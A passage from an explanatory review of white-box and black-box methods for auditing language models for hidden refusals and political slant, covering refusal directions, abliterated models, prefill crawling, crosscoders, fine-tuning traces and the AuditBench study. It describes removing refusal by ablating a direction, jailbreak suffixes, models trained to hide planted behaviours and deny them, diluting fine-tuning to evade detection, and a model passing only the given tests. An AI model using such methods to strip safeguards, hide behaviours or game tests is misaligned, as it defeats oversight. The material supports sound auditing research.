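Several controls make the result more convincing. The test prompts did not overlap with those used to find the direction. A separate model judged whether the answers were actually harmful, because a search for phrases like "I'm sorry" cannot distinguish a compliant answer from gibberish. Arditi and colleagues also rejected candidate directions whose removal noticeably changed the model's responses to harmless prompts, and avoided ones that might work only by blocking the opening word of a refusal.

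Arditi and colleagues also gave the altered models standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and most scores hardly changed. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The largest model of each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points on it. The researchers point out that its questions deal with misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the things models refuse. So the direction may also affect how a model handles contested claims that it does answer.

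In a further experiment, they used the direction only to measure the model's activations. Adding certain nonsense strings to a harmful request can make a model answer it. In the smallest Qwen model, one such string reduced the activations' similarity to the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. The full harmful request was still present, so the measurement tracked the model's behaviour and not just the wording of the request, as an auditor would want. They acknowledge that this result comes from a single string in a single model.

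Arditi and colleagues describe their work as "more of an existence proof" than a study of how best to find the direction, and they leave open what it means, which could be "harm" or "danger". *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises later work by Zhao and colleagues that supports this caution. They found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal at different places in the prompt, and the harmfulness signal could still mark a request as harmful when someone had tricked the model into answering it. An auditor who measures at the wrong place may therefore mistake harmfulness for refusal.

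Others have since used the finding to suppress the refusal direction in models' weights and publish the modified copies, known as "abliterated" models. Any slant in the original model's answers may remain.

### A reproduction on a small computer

The measurement can be done without a laboratory. Leung (2026), in *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, repeated the test on models small enough for one graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. Leung describes himself as new to interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. Before running anything, he fixed in code how large an effect would have to be for him to count it, a precaution some professionals don't take.

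He could not run the test on the first model he chose, Google's Gemma 3 1B, because it refused only about 40 per cent of the harmful requests to begin with. He had decided in advance that a rate below 50 per cent would be too low to measure a drop. He kept to that threshold, recorded that he could not determine with this procedure whether the model has a refusal direction, and moved on to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which refused every harmful request in his test set.

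He also repeated each half of the test with a random direction of the same length, because any large enough disturbance can change a model's behaviour.

| Refusal rate in Qwen2.5-1.5B | Unaltered model | With the refusal direction | With a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, direction removed | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Harmless requests, direction added | 16% | 84% | 9% |

A repeat with a fresh sample of prompts gave similar results, with refusal rates of 12 per cent after the direction was removed and 94 per cent after it was added.

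The random control is more informative in the addition half than in the removal half. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any activation, so removing it changes very little. If an activation has 1,500 numbers, its component along a random direction accounts on average for only 1/1,500 of its squared length. It is therefore unsurprising that the refusal rate stayed at 100 per cent after the random direction was removed. In the addition half, the two pushes were equally large, but only the refusal direction produced refusals.

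Removing a direction that represents a meaningful feature is a stricter control than removing a random one. When Frank tested political refusals, he used directions for sentiment and formality as well as random ones. Across five models, none of these control directions changed the refusal rate by more than 8.3 percentage points, a difference of only a handful of prompts in the model with the largest change.

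Leung concludes that one direction was enough to increase or reduce this model's refusals, but that this does not show that the model stores refusal along a single axis.

### Many kinds of refusal under one control

Models also decline requests for reasons that have little to do with harm, such as when a request is incomplete, asks for something the model can't do, or assumes the model has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including these, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

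The directions were clearly different. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of them was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, or an angle of roughly 60 degrees, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. But a typical pair was still much more similar than two random directions, which would have a cosine near zero in so large a space.

Joad and colleagues then added each direction in turn and tested the models on 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign, chosen so that each unaltered model refused exactly half of each kind. In Gemma, each of the 11 directions raised the refusal rate to at least 92 per cent on the harmful prompts and at least 93 per cent on the benign ones. The model still handled about half of the prompts correctly, so adding a direction made it refuse more without making it better at telling harmful requests from benign ones.

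They compare the effect to a single control knob. Most of the rates above are so close to 100 per cent that differences between the directions would be hard to see, although Joad and colleagues report the same overall pattern for weaker pushes. The exception was in Qwen, where adding the direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect. The model refused 50 per cent of harmful prompts and 47 per cent of benign ones.

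The choice of direction had more effect on how the models refused. The direction from requests that treat the model as a person made the models stress that they were not human, and the one from incomplete requests made them say curtly that they were confused. Other directions produced moral judgements or professional disclaimers.

Removing the direction also showed differences between refusals that adding it had not. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the incomplete, impossible or similarly unsuitable requests. To explain this, they used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to break activations into many features, with only a few active at a time. The 11 categories shared a small core of features, but many other features were tied to particular styles or subjects, such as legal disclaimers. This is consistent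 with the results of Arditi and colleagues, because they studied only the refusal of harmful requests and because one direction can control a behaviour that the model arrives at in several ways.

### Refusals that the usual direction misses

Some refusals seem to lie largely outside any direction that researchers compute from harmful requests. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested how many directions are needed to control refusal in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. One was enough for harmful requests, and different ways of computing it gave distinct directions that worked about equally well. *Minionese* summarises work by Wollschläger and colleagues that describes whole families of directions, any of which can control refusal. Two auditors can therefore find different refusal directions in the same model without either making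 a mistake.

Wang and colleagues also instructed the models to refuse every request. One model then declined to explain the difference between nuclear fission and fusion. Removing the direction for harmful requests did little to reduce these refusals, and even five directions together could not reliably control them.

This result is preliminary because it comes from only two models, but it would matter for locating a restriction. If a company's system prompt tells the model to avoid a subject, the resulting refusals may have only a small projection onto the usual refusal direction. A refusal with a small projection might even be a clue that the system prompt caused it, but using the direction this way would need its own test.

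A refusal direction found in one language can also fail to detect refusal in another. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that, in the model it studies, the Belarusian refusal direction was close to the English one. The Bashkir direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the English one at the layer the researchers used, and the Bashkir refusal signal was strongest at a much later layer. An auditor who relied on the English direction at the researchers' layer could wrongly conclude that a Bashkir prompt triggered no refusal signal.

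Political censorship is the most important case for an audit of values. Frank computed one direction for sensitive Chinese political subjects and another for harmful requests, and found the two nearly perpendicular in four out of five models. In those four, a direction computed from requests about scams and weapons probably reveals little about how the model handles questions about Tiananmen. In the fifth, GLM-4-9B, the cosine between the two directions was 0.93 with one set of political prompts and 0.16 with a broader set, so the result depended heavily on the choice of prompts.

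The cosine between the harmful-request direction and the political direction also depended on the number of prompt pairs used. When Frank estimated the harmful-request direction for Yi from eight pairs, the cosine was 0.83, which suggests that the model treats the two kinds of content almost alike. With 120 pairs, it was 0.06. He recommends using at least 60 to 90 pairs for such comparisons.

Perpendicular directions for safety refusals and political censorship also don't prove that a model handles the two separately. Frank reports that in Qwen3-8B, removing the direction for harmful requests affected political censorship too. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) notes that researchers lack systematic methods for telling the two apart, and the refusal direction has not provided one.

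### When the model skips its reasoning

Researchers can also find a refusal direction from the model's own replies, without sorting requests into harmful and harmless. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) sampled the beginnings of a model's replies to each prompt and used them to score the prompt from −1 (full compliance) to 1 (full refusal). They gave more weight to prompts with clearer scores and used prompts with uncertain outcomes as the zero point. They call the resulting direction a refusal–compliance vector and found one in each of eight open models.

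Projections on this vector rose and fell with the refusal scores. Cyberey and Evans call the correlation "decent", but they may have slightly overestimated it, because they measured it on the same prompts they had used to choose among candidate vectors. The vector also passed the addition half of the causal test. On everyday harmless instructions, adding it raised the average probability of refusal from 3 per cent or less to at least 93 per cent in six models, but only to 69 per cent in Yi and 47 per cent in Llama 2.

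Cyberey and Evans then studied three models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Like R1, these models sometimes leave their written reasoning blank, which the researchers call "thought suppression". They compared 1,455 prompts that the Chinese Communist Party would probably object to with 513 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones.

| Distilled model | Sensitive prompts refused | Sensitive prompts with reasoning skipped | Sensitive prompts with reasoning skipped but no refusal | Harmful prompts with reasoning skipped |
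|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 25% | 60% | 35% | 2% |
| Qwen-7B | 32% | 75% | 44% | 5% |
| Qwen-32B | 44% | 75% | 33% | 3% |

Counting refusals would have missed these cases, which make up more than a third of the sensitive prompts for the two smaller models and just under a third for the largest. The answers in these cases were often closer to the Chinese government's position.

Cyberey and Evans looked for a separate vector for skipping the reasoning, since this is a different behaviour from refusing. They found one in the 7B model by comparing prompts by how likely the model was to skip its reasoning. Projections onto this vector tracked skipping more closely than projections onto the refusal–compliance vector tracked refusals. This makes sense because a model can phrase a refusal in many ways, whereas the next token shows whether it will reason. Sensitive prompts had the highest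 projections on average, followed by harmful prompts and then harmless ones.

When the researchers subtracted the vector, the model resumed its reasoning and could list reasons why the Tiananmen Square incident is a taboo subject, so it evidently had this information already.

Their example about Taiwan is harder to interpret. The unaltered model skipped its reasoning and upheld the One-China principle. With a moderate change it acknowledged that the matter is complicated, and with a larger one it described Taiwan as an independent nation. Because the stance varied with the strength of the change, and nothing in the experiment identifies which answer is the model's real view, the example doesn't show that the vector had been hiding a belief in Taiwan's independence.

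These results seem to conflict with those of Naseh and colleagues, who found that the distilled models censored at most 0.3 per cent of the prompts that R1 censors. The two studies used different prompts, but that alone can hardly explain such a gap. Formatting may be the reason. DeepSeek recommends starting the reply in a way that makes these models reason, and a tester who did so would have prevented the behaviour that Cyberey and Evans counted. If so, differences in how their software formats prompts could lead two people to disagree about whether the same downloaded model is censored.

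### What an auditor can read from the direction

If a direction passes both halves of the test, the auditor knows that the model represents something that controls refusal, and can measure how strongly a given prompt triggers it. The auditor can then look for prompts that the model answered but came close to refusing. For example, if a model answers all of a thousand questions about strikes, the questions about the invented miners' strike, whose leaders were arrested, might still have much higher projections onto the direction than the rest. The auditor could ask those questions another twenty times, reword them, or read the answers with more suspicion. These comparisons work only within one model. Frank tried Qwen3-8B's political direction in GLM-4-9B, and it had no meaningful effect on refusals.

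An auditor can learn only about the subjects they think to ask about, because a refusal direction does not contain a list of forbidden ones. If nobody asks about the miners' strike, the direction will not reveal whether the model refuses to discuss it. The choice of prompts also affects how well a direction works on subjects the auditor already knows to test. In Qwen3-8B, a direction that Frank computed from questions about Tiananmen alone eliminated refusals on that subject, while one computed from eight subjects together lowered political refusals only from about 24 to 18 per cent.

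An auditor also can't learn from the direction who decided that the model should refuse. A developer might have trained the model on a regulator's list, or on another company's cautious answers, and the resulting directions could look alike. It is also possible that nobody decided, so a refusal direction is not in itself evidence that a developer put the refusals there on purpose. Joad and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues, which found that models already refuse a good deal before post-training, and that refusal directions from chat models also work in these earlier versions.

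The largest gap in what a refusal direction shows is slant, because many evasive answers are not refusals. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that four Chinese models deflected or heavily hedged in 23 per cent of their answers to political questions in Chinese, compared with 2 per cent in English.

Frank saw refusals disappear in newer Qwen models. He asked each model 16 pointed questions about Chinese politics in Chinese. Qwen3-8B, released in April 2025, refused four of them. Qwen3.5-4B, released in February 2026, refused none, and its answers got the worst possible average score for repeating the Party's narrative. An AI model assigned these scores, and Frank found that it labelled incomplete answers as evasive too readily, so the exact score is not very reliable. An auditor who put these questions to Qwen3.5-4B would have no refused prompts to average, and so could not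 compute a refusal direction from them.

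## Can an auditor find a bias nobody has named in advance?

An auditor who counts refusals or computes a refusal direction starts with a suspicion about some subject. An auditor without one could send the model random prompts and check the answers, but would need to check a great many to find a rare behaviour.

### The cost of searching at random

Suppose a model misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000. By the formula in the first section, n random prompts all miss the problem with probability 0.999ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, this has to fall to 0.05, which gives

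n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

or about 3,000 prompts. An auditor who stops after 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of having seen nothing. If the model misbehaves on only half of its attempts at the troublesome prompts, the auditor needs about 6,000.

A developer can send 3,000 prompts with a short script, but then has to judge the answers, and on average only three will show the behaviour. A judging model that wrongly flags 1 per cent of normal answers will add about 30 false alarms. It is also hard to tell a judge what to look for when nobody has described the bias.

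An auditor who knows which subject to test needs far fewer prompts. Suppose the prompts that trigger the behaviour all concern labour disputes, a subject that accounts for one prompt in 100. Then one in ten prompts about labour disputes triggers the behaviour, and testing 29 of these prompts gives the same 95 per cent chance of seeing it. A method that points the auditor towards labour disputes therefore cuts the number of prompts needed by a factor of about 100, even if it can't show what is wrong with the answers.

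### Making a model list what it refuses

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, get such pointers from the model itself. They use prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's reply and letting the model continue. A model may decline to say what it won't discuss, but if its reply already begins "Okay, I remember the full list of topics I should avoid includes:", a list is the most natural continuation. With reasoning models, they put these words at the start of the written reasoning.

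Their program, the Iterated Prefill Crawler, uses topics the model refuses to discuss to find others, as a search engine's crawler follows links from one web page to the next. It starts from the phrase "a sensitive topic", prefills the reply and keeps the first ten items that the model lists. It translates Chinese items into English and discards those that closely resemble items it already has. For each item left, it has the model write six requests for help with that topic and then answer them. If the model refuses at least half the time, the program adds the topic to its collection. Each new round starts from a randomly chosen topic in the collection.

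The test is essential because a model made to continue a list will do so even if it refuses nothing on it. The method of testing also matters. When Rager and colleagues asked only "What do you think of [topic]?", they caught refusals about subjects like fraud but missed those that depend on the type of request, such as requests for the model's personal preference.

The researchers tested the method on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose safety training data is public and covers 36 topics. The crawler found 30 of these topics within 1,000 prompts, including every topic about harm, privacy or misinformation. (The paper's abstract gives 31, but its detailed results add up to 30.) The six topics the crawler missed included requests to describe a dream, requests for recommendations and questions nobody can answer.

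But asking Tulu directly what it refuses, in about two dozen different ways, found 28 of the 36 topics with fewer prompts. So prefilling found only two more topics on the one model whose forbidden topics are known. The case for prefilling is stronger on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. The crawler found politically sensitive Chinese topics that direct questions missed, including human rights, protests and the status of Taiwan. Since DeepSeek has not published its training data, nobody knows what share of that model's forbidden topics the crawler found.

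The team also crawled Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, Perplexity's R1-1776-70B and Anthropic's closed Claude Haiku 3.5. The models' refusals were much the same on crime and differed mostly on politics. The most useful discovery was that a compressed copy of Perplexity's model refused requests about Chinese politics. Perplexity had trained the model to remove Chinese censorship and had found none when it tested the model on a fixed set of questions.

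Rager and colleagues also measured how well blank reasoning, which R1 and its relatives sometimes show, predicts refusal. In a balanced set of 300 replies from DeepSeek-R1-70B, 96 per cent of the refusals had blank reasoning, but only 60 per cent of the replies with blank reasoning were refusals. The others included short harmless answers and longer ones that followed the Chinese government's position. An auditor could therefore use blank reasoning to pick out replies worth reading without choosing a subject first. Blank reasoning seems to be more a symptom of refusal than a cause, because when the researchers forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three.

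Anyone who runs an open-weight model can prefill its replies, which the APIs for OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models did not support when the study appeared. But the crawler looks only for refusals, and it starts by asking about sensitive topics. If a model always gives a false account of the miners' strike but never refuses to discuss it, the crawler will not report a problem.

### Breaking activations into features

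Researchers can look for slant inside the model instead. A refusal direction requires sorted prompts, but a sparse autoencoder works on unsorted text. It is a separate, much simpler network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large stock:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here x is the activation, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is how active that feature is. Training adjusts the directions to make the sum as close as possible to x, while a limit on the number of active features keeps almost every f at zero.

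The stock usually contains many more features than the activation has numbers, because researchers believe that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which makes the concepts overlap. Limiting how many features can be active at once helps to separate them. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the stock contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation equals both 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) and 5 × (0.6, 0.8). An autoencoder that can use only one feature at a time can reproduce the activation exactly only with (0.6, 0.8). That was the refusal direction in the earlier invented example, so an autoencoder could in principle find such a direction without anyone sorting the prompts first.

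Features come without names, so researchers label them by collecting the passages that activate each one most and asking a person, or more often another language model, what the passages have in common. The label therefore describes the text that activates the feature, and may not describe how the feature affects the model's answers.

### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

One model can easily yield a hundred thousand features, and most of them concern ordinary things. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, narrow the search by looking for features that one model has and another lacks. They compare this to how programmers review the changes between two versions of a program instead of rereading the whole program.

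A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models. Each feature has a single activity level but two directions, one for each model, because the two models' activations have different coordinates. If dᴬ and dᴮ are a feature's directions in models A and B, the ratio

‖dᴬ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖)

shows how far the feature belongs to model A. It is about one half for a feature that both models use equally and close to 1 for a feature found only in A.

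Standard crosscoders are poor at finding these exclusive features. A shared feature reduces the reconstruction error in both models, while an exclusive one helps with only one, so training favours shared features. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved 5 per cent of the 131,072 features for each model, or about 6,550 each, and left the other 90 per cent to be shared. Because a feature reserved for model A has no direction in model B, training does not push it to become shared.

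They tested the design on artificial data where they knew which concepts belonged to which model. The design found more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, though usually with more false positives. They consider this a good trade for safety auditing, since later checks can remove a false positive but can't recover a feature the search missed.

They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and they compared GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with a Qwen3-8B model that DeepSeek had trained further. For each comparison, they trained the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations, recorded while both models read the same mixture of web pages and chat conversations.

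Pairing the activations needs care because the models divide text into tokens differently. One may treat "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9". The researchers' program extends the shorter piece until the two pieces match, then pairs the activations at the last token of each. When tested on 1,000 texts for each pair of models, it aligned more than 99 per cent of them.

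### From thousands of features to a handful

In the comparison of Llama with Qwen, 4,133 of Llama's reserved features and 5,129 of Qwen's were both active and clear enough to label. That was too many for people to examine, so Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which had written the labels, flagged 351 of Llama's and 251 of Qwen's that might matter for safety. The researchers followed up the most promising.

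At this stage, the search depended on naming biases in advance. The instructions to Claude listed the kinds of harm to look for, including bias, unfairness and "censorship or information filtering", and ended with a catch-all for other concerning behaviour. A feature with a harmless-sounding label, such as praise for one company's products, could still easily have gone unflagged. The crosscoder can be run without a hypothesis about values, but a person or a judging model still needs one to choose among thousands of features.

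Qwen's reserved set contained a feature that the researchers call "CCP alignment". Its automatic label mentioned only Chinese human rights issues, dissent and persecution, so the label alone did not show that the feature affected whose side the model took. The researchers also found narrower features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's lending to developing countries. Llama's reserved set contained a feature for American exceptionalism, the idea that the United States is a uniquely great nation.

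In the second comparison, the researchers found another CCP alignment feature, this time in DeepSeek's model. In GPT-OSS-20B, they found a feature that controls whether the model refuses requests for copyrighted text, and another that makes it claim to be ChatGPT.

### Checking the features by steering

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the main features by adding or subtracting their directions while a model answered 30 prompts on the subject. The prompts for CCP alignment included a question about whether Taiwan exists as a sovereign nation, and those for American exceptionalism included one about whether the United States is the greatest country in the world. Claude Opus 4.1 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for ideological alignment and, separately, for coherence.

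Adding the CCP alignment feature made Qwen's answers more favourable to the Party, and subtracting it made them less so. In one example, the unaltered model refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. It produced propaganda when the feature was added and a more truthful answer when the feature was subtracted. Steering Llama in the corresponding way had almost no effect.

The ratings are a limited measure of slant because they combine it with refusal. On Claude's scale for CCP alignment, a smooth refusal to discuss Tiananmen scored 3 out of 5, so a model that stopped refusing could get a lower score even if its new answers were still somewhat one-sided. The researchers would have needed to score refusal and slant separately to tell which had changed.

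The evidence that Llama has a bias toward American exceptionalism is weaker. Adding the feature made Llama assert American superiority, while Qwen stayed at the lowest possible score. But subtracting it from Llama produced no interpretable change, so the feature passed only half of the causal test that researchers apply to refusal directions. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's example, the unaltered Llama gave a balanced answer. The researchers also steered at strengths of up to 10, where 1 matches the feature's highest activity in the training text. Llama evidently has a direction that can produce nationalist answers, but the experiment doesn't show that its ordinary answers have a nationalist slant.

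The copyright feature passed both halves of the test. Subtracting it stopped GPT-OSS-20B from refusing to write out protected works, although the model mostly made up the text instead of reproducing it. Adding it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

The copyright feature is also the best evidence that the method can find something its users didn't expect. Jiralerspong and Bricken say they had hypothesised the ideological features from earlier work by Rager and colleagues, but did not know about the copyright mechanism beforehand. However, it was not well hidden, since someone who asked GPT-OSS-20B for the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book would probably have run into it.

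### False leads and missed features

Being unique to one model is a poor guide to whether a feature matters. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of the features the crosscoder assigned to one model had no meaningful effect on behaviour. They also scored features for exclusivity by testing whether a feature has a similar effect after a separately trained translation carries it into the other model. The CCP alignment feature got the highest possible score, but a random selection of features with that score included ones about hiking trails, severe winter weather, leap years and the web framework Django.

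Some of the apparent differences are probably not real. Both models' reserved sets contained features for hacking instructions, sexual content and medical misinformation, although the two models refuse such requests in similar ways. The researchers suggest that the models may produce the same behaviour by different internal routes. They call a feature "exclusive" when one model has a distinct direction for it and the other has no direct counterpart, so Llama can still contain information about the Party's positions.

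Results also varied from one training run to the next. The researchers trained five crosscoders with reserved features on Llama and Qwen. Three reserved 5 per cent of their features for each model and differed only in their random starting point. The other two reserved 3 per cent and 1 per cent.

| Feature | Model | Runs that found it, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | Qwen | 5 |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | 4 |
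| China's lending to developing countries | Qwen | 3 |
| Taiwan | Qwen | 2 |
| Hong Kong | Qwen | 2 |
| South China Sea | Qwen | 1 |

An auditor who trained a single crosscoder would have found the broad CCP feature but might well have missed the one about Taiwan. Repeating the training helps. If each run has a 40 per cent chance of finding a feature, three independent runs have a 78 per cent chance of finding it at least once. But nobody knows the chance per run for a feature that no run has found.

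A comparison also can't reveal values that the two models have in common, because those end up among the shared features. If Llama and Qwen slant their accounts of strikes in the same way, comparing them won't expose the slant, although comparing them with a third model might. Naseh and colleagues' comparison of R1 with American models had the same limitation.

Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where a feature came from. The crosscoder can't show whether the CCP alignment feature resulted from deliberate training or from the text Qwen happened to learn from.

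### Comparing a modified copy with its original

Many downloads are further-trained versions of a well-known open model. A user who doubts one of these can often get the original to compare, but Jiralerspong and Bricken report that crosscoders can struggle with such closely related models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method that works well on one kind of modification, fine-tuning on a single narrow subject.

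They give both models the same 10,000 passages of ordinary text, which need have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they subtract the original model's activation from the modified model's and average the results over all the passages:

δ = average(h_modified − h_original)

This is similar to finding a refusal direction by taking a difference in means, but it compares two models on the same text instead of one model on two kinds of prompts. The auditor doesn't have to guess what the fine-tuning was about.

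To interpret δ, the researchers translate it into the words it most strongly suggests, and they add it to the modified model's activations to see what the model writes. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When they added δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks instead. Another model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. The words for its δ still included "cat" and "kitty", even though someone reading the training data would have found no mention of cats.

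To avoid relying on their own interpretations, the team used an AI agent based on GPT-5 to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning from these results. They tested the agent on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Most had learnt false facts from invented documents, while others had been trained on harmful advice or trained to hide a secret word in a game. A second AI model, given the true purpose, graded the agent's descriptions from 1 to 5.

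| What the agent had | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and up to 5 prompts to both models | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Up to 50 prompts to both models, without activation differences | 39% | 1% |

The differences helped enormously, but a grade of 2 requires little detail. For a model with false beliefs about baking, the agent could earn it by identifying cake baking as the subject, without mentioning any of the false claims. If somebody fine-tuned Llama on a thousand articles that blame the miners for the strike, the method would quite likely reveal that the training concerned a strike, but it might not show which side the articles took. The auditor would then know to ask about strikes, which would make the rest of the search much easier.

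Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document concerns baking, the model can improve its predictions by making baking-related text more likely in every context. They tested this by replacing the part of the modified model's activations along δ with the corresponding part from the original model. This made the three models they tried worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, as expected, and made two of them better at predicting ordinary text.

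This explanation suggests that mixing unrelated text into the training data would weaken the traces. Adding one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts weakened them considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade never rose above 2. One small Llama model learnt the false facts noticeably less well from the mixed data, but the drop was much smaller in the other two models. Someone could probably hide a modification this way without much difficulty, and a developer who mixes in ordinary text to preserve a model's general abilities might hide one by accident.

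The method also found little or no trace of the broad training that turns a text predictor into a chat model, so it is better suited to checking a stranger's narrow modification of Qwen than to finding the values that Alibaba gave Qwen.

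## Do tools that read a model's internals beat careful questioning?

Refusal directions, crosscoders and activation differences all require access to a model's weights, whereas questioning a model requires only the ability to send it prompts. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only ask questions miss too much.

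### The argument for white-box access

An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to a system and study the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations and the ability to fine-tune. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets full white-box access but usually little outside-the-box access.

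Casper and colleagues object to black-box audits mainly because a model has far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors test only those they think are relevant. A developer who knows the test can train the model to pass it without fixing the fault. Auditors can find faults by questioning a model, but no finite number of questions can rule them out.

White-box access lets auditors do three things that questioning alone does not. They can search automatically for prompts that make the model fail, using gradients, which show how small changes to an input would change the output. They can study the model's activations. They can also fine-tune the model to bring out abilities or knowledge that it was trained to hide.

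The paper illustrates the second point with sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter a user's opinions. An auditor who finds no flattery in a thousand conversations has weak evidence that the model never flatters. The evidence would be much stronger if no classifier could predict from the model's activations whether the user was a conservative or a liberal, because a model can't adapt to something it doesn't represent. The logic is sound, but an auditor will seldom get that result, because a model that can hold a conversation nearly always represents what users have just said about themselves, whether or not it flatters them.

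*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Its strongest point is that black-box tests measure the system's real behaviour, since they examine the outputs users receive. A pattern in the activations still has to be connected to that behaviour.

"White-box access" also covers two separate benefits. An auditor can read or alter the model's activations, and can run and retrain the model in ways that a company's chat service does not allow. The second benefit does not require looking at activations. Casper and colleagues surveyed earlier research and did not compare the two, but newer experiments make a comparison possible.

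### Searching 56 models for a planted behaviour

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing tools on 56 models in which they had planted hidden behaviours. They built the models from Llama 3.3 70B, using 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattery, show up in almost any conversation, while others appear only when certain subjects come up. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is sceptical of AI regulation when a user asks about specific legislation.

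The team implanted each behaviour in two ways. In the first, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In the second, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a fictional model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour, and later told the model that it was PRISM-4.

Many of these models revealed the behaviour when asked, so the team trained them not to. The milder version of this training had the model imitate answers rewritten to leave out the behaviour. The tougher version also used the original, revealing answers as examples of what to avoid. The team combined 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and the two versions of this training to produce 56 models.

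The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if another AI model judged that any of them described the behaviour. The team did 16 runs for each model and tool.

Three of the black-box tools changed the text the target had to continue. The investigator could write the start of the target's answer, have the target write the user's next message, or give it plain text without the usual markers that separate user from assistant. Each tool also had a version in which a second AI model helped by writing and running many varied prompts.

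| Tool added to ordinary chat | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of the three black-box tools, without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilled answers, with the helper | 51.6% |
| User messages written by the target, with the helper | 53.2% |
| Plain-text completion, with the helper | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools included two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On models given the milder training against confession, these tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent if the models had learnt from documents, but left it at about 34 per cent if they had learnt from conversations. On models given the tougher training, the tools made the success rate slightly lower than with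 chat alone, by 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 points for conversation-trained ones.

The black-box tools did best, but the table shows that they achieved nothing without the helper. Most of their advantage came from trying many different prompts, and the white-box tools had no comparable help doing this. For instance, the autoencoders and activation oracles used activations from 50 general questions, which may not have triggered a behaviour that appears only in discussions of legislation.

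Plain-text completion also worked unusually well on the half of the models that were trained on documents about PRISM-4, because such models tend to write similar documents when they continue plain text. On those models, the tool succeeded in 86.6 per cent of investigations after the milder training and 82.6 per cent after the tougher one. In the hardest group, which had learnt from conversations and had the tougher training, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat.

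The gap between white-box and black-box tools was smaller for some models than on average. For one version of the model that opposes AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 when it also had sparse autoencoders, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with each of two black-box tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and no white-box tool helped to find that. When this model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, which helped the investigator find the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

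### When a revealing tool does not help

Sheshadri and colleagues report a "tool-to-agent gap", by which they mean that a tool can produce good evidence without making the investigator more successful.

Sometimes the investigator barely used the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text completion without the helper, it never tried the tool. At other times the tool misled it. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its effort on those. It also sometimes failed to see what a correct clue meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles and code.

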